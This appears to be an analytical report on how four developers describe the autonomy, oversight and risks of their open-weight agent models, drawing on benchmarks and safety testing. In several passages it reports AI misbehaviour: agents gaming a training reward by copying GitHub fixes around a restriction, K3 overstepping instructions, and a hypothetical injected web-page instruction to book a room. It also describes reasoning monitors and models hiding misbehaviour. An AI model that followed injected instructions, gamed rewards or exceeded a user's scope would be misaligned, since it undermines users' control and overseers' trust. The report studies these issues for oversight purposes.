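In September DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, largely as a way to make agents cheaper. Charges for re-reading an agent's growing history can be a large part of the bill, and the new model stores that history more compactly. The company also said that requests for V4-Pro on its own service would go to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, though anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro could keep using it.

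DeepSeek's boldest wording came in October, when it titled the note for an updated V4.1-Flash "Wish-Driven Programming Made Real" and advertised that the model can "build complete projects from scratch" (DeepSeek, 2026). The title suggests that the user supplies a wish and the model does everything else. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning with "self-feedback", but doesn't say what the model judged about its own work. The four examples, shown as animations, include a 3D model of the Forbidden City and a browser racing game. The note doesn't include the prompts, so readers can't tell how detailed a request has to be. It also omits the running times and the number of failed attempts.

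### DeepSeek's own harness

DeepSeek published DeepSeek Harness, software for running agents, on the same day as the finished V4-Pro. noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026) reports that the code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. According to 光子星球's *DeepSeek Harness，“杀死”Agent黑箱* (2026), DeepSeek has summed up the idea in the formula model + harness = agent. This gives the harness a much larger role than the "model-as-agent" idea behind K2 Thinking does.

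With the harness, a model can read a project, edit files, run commands and give parts of a job to subagents. *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness震撼开源* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a trial with V4-Flash. The testers asked for a first-person zombie shooter and did nothing more until the game was ready, a little over 30 minutes later. They found it imperfect but quite playable. This was one informal trial, but outsiders ran it, and they reported how long it took and that they did not intervene. DeepSeek's own examples from October include neither detail.

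DeepSeek's slogan for the harness, "Everything is a Plugin", is fairly literal. Even the agent loop is one line in a configuration file, as noze found. 机器之心 notes that users can also add or remove the component that sets security policy. A company or individual user could therefore install stricter approval rules than DeepSeek's defaults, or remove the rules.

Many users change the set-up. Amplifying's *deepseek harness*, a page that tracks the product, cites DeepSeek's figures for early November: 1.54 million daily users, about 35,000 plugins by outside developers, and around 60% of active users who had built or installed at least one plugin. DeepSeek's defaults may therefore be a poor guide to how much freedom the agents have in use. The company was still changing the design that autumn. It released a new agent architecture on 31 October, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek 最新发布* (2026).

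### Six questions for V3.1, V3.2 and V4

| Question | V3.1 | V3.2 | V4 and V4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the subject of the verbs? | Training, which "boosts" multi-step work | The model, mostly in the report | The model, which is "driving" DeepSeek's coding |
| Who sets the goal? | Not stated | The user; in training, often another agent | The user, with a "wish" by October 2026 |
| Who chooses the steps? | The model, by implication | The model, from the tools available | The model, in a harness the user picks |
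| How long does it run unattended? | Not stated | No time given; 364 steps on average in one search test | No time given; memory for a million tokens |
| Where does a person approve? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated in the release notes |
| What limits are stated? | None | Redundant checking, long outputs, weaker on complex tasks | Slightly behind closed models on agent tasks |

Nearly every informative answer in the table comes from a technical report. DeepSeek's release notes are extremely short. The English note for the finished V4-Pro is a little over a hundred words, about a third of them on prices, and its description of the agent improvements is "Major Agent upgrades with strong production gains!" The V3.2 note doesn't mention the redundant checking, so a developer who read only the note wouldn't learn about the fault until a run stalled.

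The short notes avoid some of the problems in Moonshot's and Alibaba's posts. DeepSeek doesn't present one successful 13-hour run as a general ability, or call its model a colleague. However, it gives users little help in deciding how closely to watch an agent. The V4 report recommends a mode with more reasoning for planning and "medium-risk decisions", but that advice doesn't cover whether a person should also check the decision. In practice, that depends on the harness. In Claude Code's default mode, V4 can read files freely but needs the user's approval before it edits one, while the zombie game was made without any intervention from the testers.

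## How does OpenAI describe gpt-oss?

OpenAI describes gpt-oss as a component that developers build into their own agents. It released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, the month after Moonshot launched K2 as a model that "acts". Like K2, the gpt-oss models can search the web, run code and choose a long series of steps, but OpenAI says much less about what they might do alone.

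### A model for other people's workflows

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), says the models "are designed to be used within agentic workflows". "To be used" implies a user, here the developer building the workflow. In the post, developers also set the reasoning effort, fine-tune the models and deploy them on their own systems, whereas Kimi is the subject of nearly every verb in Moonshot's K2 post. Near the end, OpenAI's post describes people around the world building and innovating "with powerful, accessible tools in their hands", meaning the models.

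OpenAI repeats the sentence about agentic workflows in the model card, but describes the models' instruction following as "strong" there and "exceptional" in the post. The word "autonomous" never appears in the post. In the card, OpenAI uses "autonomously" to describe what an agent has to do in a simulated cyberattack.

OpenAI doesn't define "agentic workflow." The phrase could refer to either preset workflows or agents that direct themselves, a distinction Anthropic draws.

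In the post's main example of tool use, gpt-oss-120b is clearly acting as an agent in Anthropic's sense. A user tells the model that details about it have leaked onto the internet, and asks how many "experts" (specialised sub-networks) each of its layers has. The model searches the web, finds nothing useful and tries a broader search. It makes 28 browsing calls in all, eventually finding an article, and answers that each layer has 128 experts, of which four are active at a time. The model card gives the same numbers.

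That is more calls than K2 made for the London concert plan. OpenAI also prints the user's question and extracts from the model's reasoning, so readers can see more of the run than in Moonshot's demonstrations. But the model only read web pages, so a mistake would have done little more than waste time.

OpenAI was less restrained in a launch-day social media post, quoted by ScienceAlert, where it invited people to "watch how gpt-oss builds a video game". This wording presents the model as the one building the game, as Moonshot's posts do with its models.

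The difference in wording probably has more to do with OpenAI's business than with the model's ability. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b scored only about three points below K2. OpenAI also sells hosted models and finished agents. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the open models "complementary" to the company's other products. In the launch post, OpenAI directs developers who want built-in tools or image input to its paid service.

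### Six questions for the post and the card

| Question | Launch post | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| What is the subject of the verbs? | Mostly OpenAI and developers; the model in the demonstrations | Mostly OpenAI; the model when it calls tools or follows instructions |
| Who sets the goal? | The user, in the browsing example | The user, within limits set by whoever runs the model and whoever builds the product |
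| Who chooses the steps? | The model, in the browsing example | The model, from the tools it has been given |
| How long does it run unattended? | No time given; 28 calls in one example | No time given |
| Where does a person approve? | Not stated | Not stated, though the model can show the user a plan |
| What limits are stated? | Not for medical diagnosis; raw reasoning unsuitable for users | Also, developers may need extra safeguards, and users can override instructions more easily than with o4-mini |

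OpenAI says as little about approval as Moonshot does, but it has a better reason. It released gpt-oss for use in other companies' harnesses, and approval rules belong in the harness. The model card says gpt-oss can write "preambles", short messages that outline a longer plan for the user. A harness could wait for the user's consent after a preamble, but the card doesn't tell developers to require this.

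### Three kinds of tools

OpenAI trained the models to use tools through reinforcement learning, using methods similar to those for o3, one of its closed reasoning models. The browsing tool has one function for searching and another for opening a page. The Python tool runs code in a notebook that keeps its state, so a table the model loads in one call is still there in the next.

The third kind is any function a developer defines. The developer gives the function's name and the inputs it needs, and that description is the model's only information about it. A shop could provide one function to look up an order and another to issue a refund. This kind matters most for autonomy because such functions can spend money or delete records.

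The models can also work without these tools, and the instructions at the start of a session specify which ones are available. A developer can therefore remove the browser by changing a few words in those instructions, or give the same model access to a company's payment system. OpenAI supplies what it calls "basic reference harnesses" for running the tools.

OpenAI says far less about this training than Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek do about theirs. In the card, OpenAI mentions problems from "coding, math, science, and more" but doesn't explain how it made or scored the tool-use tasks. Readers can't tell, for instance, whether the training included asking a user before taking a risky step.

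### A message format with separate channels

The gpt-oss models read and write in a format called harmony, which labels every message with its author's role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model) or tool. The system message typically comes from whoever runs the model, and the developer message from whoever builds a product on it.

The model's output goes into three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for requests to call developer-defined functions, and "final" for answers to the user.

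In the card's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The system message sets reasoning effort to low, and the developer message describes one available function. The model reasons briefly, then writes a request to call the function. The loop then works as it does in Codex, with the result arriving in a tool message and the answer going into the final channel. On a longer task, the model can switch between reasoning and tool calls many times before it answers.

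The channels help with supervision because they let a program distinguish the model's requests for action from its reasoning. For example, a harness can stop every request to issue a refund without interpreting the model's prose. It can also keep the reasoning for a reviewer while hiding it from customers, as OpenAI recommends. But the channel labels only indicate who is meant to see each message, and the harness has to enforce that.

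OpenAI calls correct use of the format "critical" to getting the best out of the models. For example, developers should remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns in a conversation. So when OpenAI describes the models as "designed to be used within agentic workflows", it is partly stating a technical requirement, because a harness that doesn't follow the format will get worse results from the same weights.

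### Whose instructions come first?

The roles also settle conflicts between instructions. The order is system, developer, user, assistant, tool, with the system message ranking highest.

The launch post includes a comic example of a rule that takes priority over the user's request. The model's instructions forbid it to say "5" in any form and tell it to use a random decimal between 4 and 5 instead. The user asks what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". In its reasoning, the model reaches the correct answer, "five", but it follows the rule and tells the user that the word is a number just under six, "about 4.73".

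Text from a tool ranks lowest. Suppose a travel company builds an assistant on gpt-oss-120b with functions to search hotels, open a hotel's page and book a room. A user asks for the cheapest refundable room in Leeds on Friday and tells the assistant not to book anything yet. The model requests a search, then opens a hotel's page. The harness returns the page's text in a tool message, which includes an instruction for AI assistants to book the room immediately to hold the rate.

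The line on the page conflicts with the user's instruction. The user ranks above the tool, so the model should treat the line as information rather than an order. It should report the room and its price without calling the booking function, and it might also warn the user about the line.

The ranking applies only to instructions. If the page gives a false price, the model may well repeat it, since the price doesn't contradict anything the user asked for. The ranking also places developers above users. If the travel company's developer message told the model to book any room under £60 at once, the model should follow that instruction, even though the user had declined the booking.

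The model learned in training to tend to follow the ranking, but nothing in the format prevents the booking. If the model requests the booking anyway, the harness will make it unless a permission rule blocks it.

There is little evidence that gpt-oss follows the lowest part of the ranking. The card describes training the models on conflicts between system, developer and user messages, and OpenAI's published tests also cover only those roles. In the test called "prompt injection hijacking", a user message, not a malicious web page, tries to make the model say "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The card contains no test like the hotel example, although the launch post says OpenAI taught the models to defend against prompt injections.

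| Test (% passed) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Prompt injection hijacking | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Withholding a phrase the developer has banned | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |
| Protecting a developer's password | 100.0 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

OpenAI acknowledges that both models generally do worse on these tests than o4-mini, its small closed reasoning model. A developer who relies on written instructions to limit an agent's actions should expect the instructions to fail sometimes. A booking function that requires the user's approval would be much safer.

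### Scores at three levels of effort

Developers can set the models' reasoning effort to low, medium or high with a short line in the system message. Higher effort makes the models reason for longer before they answer, which costs more. OpenAI reports the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt at each effort level for SWE-bench Verified and for Tau-Bench, the predecessor of Tau2-bench.

| Benchmark | Model | Low | Medium | High |
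|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 37.4 | 53.2 | 60.7 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | gpt-oss-120b | 49.4 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 35.0 | 47.3 | 54.8 |
| Tau-Bench Airline | gpt-oss-120b | 42.6 | 48.6 | 49.2 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 32.0 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

More reasoning raises the smaller model's coding score by 23 points, nearly to the larger model's level. It helps less on tasks involving airline customers. Between medium and high effort, the larger model barely improves and the smaller one's score drops by less than five points, which may be noise.

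At high effort, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, which scored 68.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 65.6 on the retail cases. gpt-oss-120b did well for a model that runs on a single graphics chip, but it failed more than a third of the coding tasks, about a third of the retail cases and half of the airline cases.

Those failure rates matter more when the model works unsupervised. Suppose someone leaves gpt-oss-120b to fix five bugs overnight, each as hard as a typical SWE-bench task. At high effort, it would fix about three correctly on average. If the job is useful only when all five fixes work, and the failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.624⁵, or about 9%, at high effort and about 2.5% at low effort. A person who checked each fix and sent the bad ones back could do much better with the same model.

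Neither benchmark measures long unattended work directly. In SWE-bench the model works alone, but each task is a single repair, and tests check the result, which a real user would have to do themselves. In Tau-Bench a simulated customer keeps replying, so the agent is never really unattended. The card's risk tests include some longer exercises that simulate network attacks, and no model completed any of them unaided.

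The scores fit OpenAI's wording quite well. They support using gpt-oss within a workflow that checks its results, but not running it unsupervised on a long job.

### OpenAI's later open-weight models

OpenAI has released more open-weight models since August 2025, but the main ones are for narrower jobs. In October, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented versions of both gpt-oss models fine-tuned to classify content. A developer supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model decides whether the text breaks the policy and explains its reasoning. For example, a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating.

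OpenAI describes the developer as having even more control than before. "The developer always decides what policy to use," and developers also decide "how, if at all," to use the model's conclusions. The model still exercises judgement when it applies a policy to an ambiguous post, but it only returns a verdict, and other software or a person acts on it.

Privacy Filter is narrower still. It finds personal information, such as names and account numbers, so that software can mask it. devtake's *OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a 1.5B PII redactor* dates its release to 22 April 2026. The model labels a whole text in one pass instead of generating a reply, so it can't request a tool or plan a next step. OpenAI calls it "one component in a broader privacy-by-design system" and says human review remains important in legal, medical and financial work. This statement about human involvement is clearer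 than any OpenAI makes about agents in either gpt-oss document.

These descriptions are more modest because the products do less, so they don't show that OpenAI changed its mind about agents. A general-purpose successor to gpt-oss would be a better comparison, but none seems to have appeared. In April 2026, OpenAI's page on Hugging Face still described the two gpt-oss models as its "new open-weight language models". The releases OpenAI listed on its research site from July to early November 2026 include GPT-5.6 and several GPT-6 models, but no open-weight models.

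OpenAI still uses gpt-oss itself. In August 2026, its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* reported how fast its new in-house chip runs gpt-oss-120b. By then, OpenAI's description of gpt-oss, its open-weight agent model, was a year old, while Moonshot and Alibaba were advertising model runs that lasted for days.

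## What do the release materials say about limits, oversight and risk?

The four developers disclose far more about what their agents can do than about how they might go wrong. OpenAI, which advertises the least autonomy of the four, is the exception on misuse because it trained harmful versions of gpt-oss to find out how dangerous the model could become. Moonshot advertises much more autonomy and gives the plainest warning that an agent may make decisions its user didn't want. The launch posts contain almost no guidance on which actions a person should approve.

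A person may misuse a model, or the model may do something nobody asked for. An approval step can catch some cases of both, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave that step out or retrain the model.

| Developer | Misuse | Unwanted actions | Human approval | Later modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | A safety evaluation of K2; data filtering for K3.1 Pro | One paragraph in the K3 launch post | Not in the K2 or K3 launch post | Only as a benefit, in the K2 launch post |
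| Alibaba | Not in the Qwen3-Coder launch post | Cheating in training, in a technical report | In the documentation for Qwen Code | Not in the Qwen3-Coder launch post |
| DeepSeek | Not in the main release notes | Needless checking, in the V3.2 report | Not in the main release notes | Not in the main release notes |
| OpenAI | Much of the model card | Briefly, in the model card | No advice on which actions need it | Harmful fine-tuning in two risk categories |

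### Moonshot's warnings about K2 and K3

Moonshot lists K2's limitations in fewer than 90 words at the end of its launch post, *Kimi K2*. On hard reasoning tasks, or when a tool's description is unclear, K2 may write so much that its answer gets cut off or its tool call is incomplete. Its performance may drop on some tasks when it has tools available, which is surprising for a model that Moonshot advertises for its tool use. It is also worse at building a complete software project from a single prompt than inside an agent harness.

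All of these are failures to do the job well. An incomplete tool call wastes time but is unlikely to hurt anyone, because the harness usually can't run it. Moonshot doesn't discuss misuse in the post and mentions modification only as a selling point, offering a base version of K2 to builders who want "full control for fine-tuning".

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) includes a safety evaluation in which the team used automated attack prompts to try to get harmful output from K2 and other open models. This mainly tests how K2 responds to hostile users, and gives much less information about what K2 might do on its own while working for a well-meaning user.

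By July 2026 Moonshot AI was warning about the second problem too. The K3 launch post lists "Excessive proactiveness" as one of three limitations. Moonshot says that because K3's training particularly emphasized long, difficult tasks, the model may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it runs into a minor problem or an ambiguous instruction.

Suppose a user asks K3 to fix a test that fails because of an outdated software library. K3 might upgrade the library throughout the project. The test would pass, but K3 would have changed programs the user never meant to touch. If this happened early in a 48-hour run, a lot of later work could depend on the change before anyone noticed.

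The warning is useful because it attributes the tendency to training, which means the tendency comes with the weights and will probably appear in any harness. But the warning is fewer than 70 words long and comes after the benchmark footnotes, while the claim that K3 works "with minimal human oversight" opens the coding section. Moonshot doesn't report how often K3 oversteps, which a user would need to know to decide how closely to watch it.

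Moonshot advises users who need firm boundaries to write more explicit constraints into the system prompt or AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. This may well help, but models sometimes break written rules, as gpt-oss did in OpenAI's tests. In the warning, Moonshot doesn't suggest an approval rule in the harness, which would block an action such as a library upgrade until the user approved it.

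Another of the three limitations affects people who run K3 outside Moonshot's software. The harness is meant to return all of K3's earlier reasoning to the model at each turn. If the harness leaves some out, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session, the quality of K3's output "may become highly unstable". Moonshot recommends a harness with verified compatibility, such as its own Kimi Code.

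K3's model card repeats the claim about minimal oversight but has no section on limitations. A developer who reads the card won't see the warning unless they follow the link to the launch post.

The card mentions safeguards only in notes about scores. Moonshot AI's in-house coding benchmark includes security tasks, so the card reports how often competing models declined them. Claude Fable 5 refused or fell back on 14 of 80 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard stopped 10. The card presents these refusals as context for the other models' scores and gives no figure for K3. K3's own safeguards didn't block exploit development when the British and US governments tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

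### K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

In October 2026 Moonshot AI changed how it trained a model because of the risk of misuse. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training. According to Maier's summary of the post's cybersecurity section in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up this training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

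Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeds if, within three attempts, it makes the program run code the agent has chosen, with the usual protections switched on. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

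| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Filtering out security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had scored about 57 points higher than K3, and filtering removed fewer than 10 of those points, so someone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a model far more capable of hacking than K3. One likely reason is that hacking and ordinary programming overlap. A model that can read a large program and work out why it crashes has already learned much of what an attacker needs. The filter may also have missed some security material.

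AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also defends the release by arguing that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

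This is the marginal risk argument that many respondents made to NTIA, and it too depends on the choice of baseline. The provider of a closed model can cut off an attacker it catches, so an equally capable open model may still add some risk. The higher score of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash supports Moonshot's case better, because that model is also open. But if each developer only has to stay behind the current leaders, the accepted level of risk rises whenever the leaders improve.

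Both K3.1 Pro scores are for versions that Moonshot trained itself, so they don't show how much work a downloader would need to train the missing skills back in, perhaps using public material on software flaws. OpenAI tried to answer this kind of question for gpt-oss more than a year earlier.

### How OpenAI tested harmful versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI devotes more than half of the gpt-oss model card to safety. The main tests follow its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework covers three categories: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do the work of building better AI. A "High" level of capability in any category calls for safeguards. OpenAI found that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b did not reach its indicative thresholds for High in any of the three.

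That result alone would be weak reassurance, because anyone can modify the weights. In the card, OpenAI quotes its "longstanding views on open model weights" to argue that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways "a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The card's text doesn't name the source, but the quotation very probably comes from OpenAI's 2024 comment to NTIA, where it made the same argument. If so, OpenAI followed its own policy advice, at least in part.

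OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, a large computing budget and the ability to collect specialised data. It then did what such an attacker might do. First, it gave gpt-oss-120b extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, to remove its tendency to refuse. It then trained the model further in each of the two fields where it thought High was plausibly within reach:

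- For biology, the model practised browsing the web and learned from data that human experts had prepared on biological risks.
- For hacking, it practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI kept these versions private. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version reached High.

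The biology version was good at answering written questions but weaker at solving practical laboratory problems. For one test, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from the ProtocolQA dataset and removed the answer options. Each question presents a published lab procedure containing a serious error, describes the result of following it and asks how to fix it. Every model OpenAI tested, including its own o3, scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. The hacking version came within three points of o3 on professional-level challenges. But even with hints, no model completed a scenario in any of five simulated networks, where it had to plan and carry out a whole attack.

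OpenAI acknowledges that the hacking results are probably lower bounds, since a better harness could raise them. The results also date from August 2025, and the weights will stay in circulation while training methods and harnesses improve, so a later attacker may get more out of the same model than OpenAI did.

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make the most dangerous open models noticeably more dangerous in biology. It planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the harmful version of gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified R1-0528. But Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's K2 came out during the testing and were about as capable as the harmful version, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly.

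If anything, the comparison understated the other models' risk, because OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned them to be harmful. Marginal risk can also depend on timing. K2's release in July made gpt-oss look less risky in August without making it any safer.

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent. For example, it added a new test of laboratory problem-solving that couldn't have been in the model's training data. It declined to run every evaluation with a harness that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain.

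### Self-improvement and the gap around autonomy

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the third category, AI self-improvement, only in its released form, because it didn't think harmful fine-tuning had a plausible chance of raising the model to High there. The models had to fix bugs in SWE-bench Verified, reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff, and replicate published AI research. They didn't beat o3 or o4-mini on any of the three tests, though they came within two points of o4-mini on the staff's code changes.

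The decision was reasonable for judging self-improvement, since o3 and o4-mini were already available and did better. But of the three categories, self-improvement is the most relevant to autonomy in ordinary work, because replicating a research paper takes many dependent steps without help. OpenAI listed "autonomous operation" as a separate high-risk area in its NTIA comment. The model card has no such category and no estimate of how much longer a fine-tuned gpt-oss could work unattended. Further training can make a large difference to this, as it did for Alibaba's coding model.

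The card contains more about misuse than about unwanted actions. It covers false statements and conflicts between instructions, but it reports no test of whether gpt-oss does more than a user asked for. Moonshot warns that K3 may do this.

OpenAI did make supervision easier by putting no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's written reasoning. It made this choice because its research had found that reading a model's reasoning can help detect misbehaviour, but that training a model not to have "bad thoughts" can teach it to hide them and misbehave anyway. A developer can add a second program that reads the reasoning and pauses the agent if it seems to be planning something the user has forbidden. OpenAI leaves developers to build this monitor and decide when a person should step in.

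### What Alibaba and DeepSeek disclose

Alibaba's most informative statements on risk are outside its launch posts. The Qwen3-Coder post doesn't discuss misuse, unwanted actions or the effects of retraining the weights. But during Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, agents tried to copy fixes from GitHub, working around a restriction to earn a reward. This is arguably stronger evidence of unwanted behaviour than Moonshot's general warning about K3. A block on commands ended the cheating, but people who download the weights don't get that block, and the technical report doesn't advise them on whether they need one.

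Of the four developers, Alibaba also gives the most practical guidance on human approval, in Qwen Code's documentation of its approval modes. However, someone who runs a Qwen model in Claude Code has little reason to read that documentation.

DeepSeek's main release notes don't discuss misuse, approval or modification. The V3.2 technical report describes how the model tends to keep checking its work until it runs out of memory, a practical fault like those Moonshot listed for K2. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek does acknowledge that attackers can get dangerous content out of the model and that further fine-tuning could undo a public model's built-in protections. That paper is about a reasoning model, and DeepSeek's notes for its later agents don't repeat the warning.

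### Are these four developers typical?

The pattern is common among agent developers, including those that use closed models. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents in more depth and found much the same.

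Researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents, using only public sources and corrections from the companies. They found nothing for 17% of all entries and for 135 of the 240 entries related to safety (56%). Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the lack of disclosure can't be peculiar to open-weight models.

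The index covers finished products, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, and leaves out information about the underlying models. A company could therefore publish a long safety report on its model and still have blank entries for the agent built on it. The gpt-oss card has a similar gap, since it covers the model in detail but leaves the finished agent to other developers. A blank entry doesn't prove that the company did no testing. The researchers gave companies four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

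Staufer and colleagues note that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, while an agent can cause harm directly. So testing whether a model refuses to write malicious code doesn't show whether an agent will delete a customer's files while tidying a folder.

By this standard, OpenAI's card is unusually thorough on misuse, and Moonshot offers more than most developers by giving before-and-after scores for K3.1 Pro. Alibaba and DeepSeek look fairly ordinary. But an omission can have more serious consequences in an open release. If customers run into trouble with a hosted agent, the company behind it can quickly add an approval step, but an open-weight developer can't add one to copies that other people already run.

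Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires a developer that advertises a two-day autonomous run to tell users which steps a person should approve. The AI Act mentions autonomy in Annex XIII, which lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One criterion covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to, but the annex doesn't specify what developers must publish. Annex XI, which sets out the technical documentation that developers must keep for regulators, doesn't mention autonomy. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from that documentation unless they pose systemic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk includes cyberattacks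 and some serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, if they cause mass casualties or enormous damage.

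## Do outside tests find the autonomy that is advertised?

Outside tests confirm part of what the launch posts advertise. Open-weight models can carry out long chains of dependent steps without help, but they often fail before the end. Kimi K3 finished a simulated cyberattack in one of ten attempts. There is less evidence on whether the models stay within their instructions, and the evidence on DeepSeek's models is unfavourable.

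### Working long, working reliably and obeying limits

Suppose a shop has an agent update its price list overnight from a supplier's spreadsheet, and tells it to leave discontinued products alone. If the agent is still working at four in the morning, it can run for hours. Its reliability depends on how often the finished list is correct. Even if it got every price right every night, it could still disobey the instruction by changing the discontinued products.

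The launch posts mostly describe how long a model can work. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* cites 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls, and Alibaba cites a 16-day project. Claims about reliability are rarer and vaguer, such as Moonshot's statement that K2 "gets the job done". On obeying limits, OpenAI advertises strong instruction following for gpt-oss, while Moonshot warns that K3 may overstep.

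Still, a phrase like "minimal human oversight" suggests all three. Few people would leave a model unsupervised for two days if they expected it to fail or not follow their instructions.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known outside measure of autonomy is the time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

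METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

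OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted when the result came out that the model's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. A curve through those two points has a k of about 0.8 and gives the following predictions.

| Time the task takes a human expert | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
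| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The last row matters for reading launch posts because a model can sometimes complete tasks far beyond its horizon. If a developer gave this model four different eight-hour jobs, and the results were independent, it would have about a 70% chance of completing at least one. A launch post can therefore feature an impressive run by a model that usually fails at jobs of that size.

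A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only with the mixed group. A user who doesn't know which group a task belongs to still has to check the result.

The horizon also can't be compared directly with the running times in launch posts. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 48-hour run could contain much more than 48 hours of human work, or a lot of waiting for software to finish. Moonshot's claim about K3's astrophysics run is closer to METR's measure, because the company estimated the work would take a researcher one to two weeks. But that was Moonshot's own estimate for one successful run, whereas METR makes six attempts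 at every task and counts the failures.

If anything, METR's tasks are easier to delegate to an agent than ordinary work, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

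### How precise are the time horizons?

Time-horizon estimates for individual models are rough. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the model hadn't changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs. METR also changed the software used to run the tests, which had a smaller effect.

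Long tasks cause the most trouble because there are few of them. The new set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the other 26 would take. METR (2026) added in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to how it analysed them as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

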